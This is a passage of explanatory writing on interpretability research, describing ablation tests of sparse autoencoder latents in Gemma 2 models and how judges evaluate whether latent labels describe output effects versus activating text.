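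By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens, though the share depends on cutoffs they set by inspection. To test whether these latents affect the predicted tokens, they set them to zero on the text that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, this changed the predicted token's score more than zeroing a comparable latent did. Other latents had large effects on attention. A label that describes activating text can't capture these effects, even if no search ever finds a counterexample to it.

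Testing whether a label describes a latent's effect on the model's output requires a separate experiment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues check whether a judge can use the label to recognize text that the model wrote with the latent amplified. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives each latent two hypotheses, one about the text that activates it and one about the output it promotes. A judge rates the evidence for a connection between them from 1 (none) to 5 (strong and specific). If the rating is 1, a counterexample to the hypothesis about activating text is no reason to doubt the hypothesis about the output.
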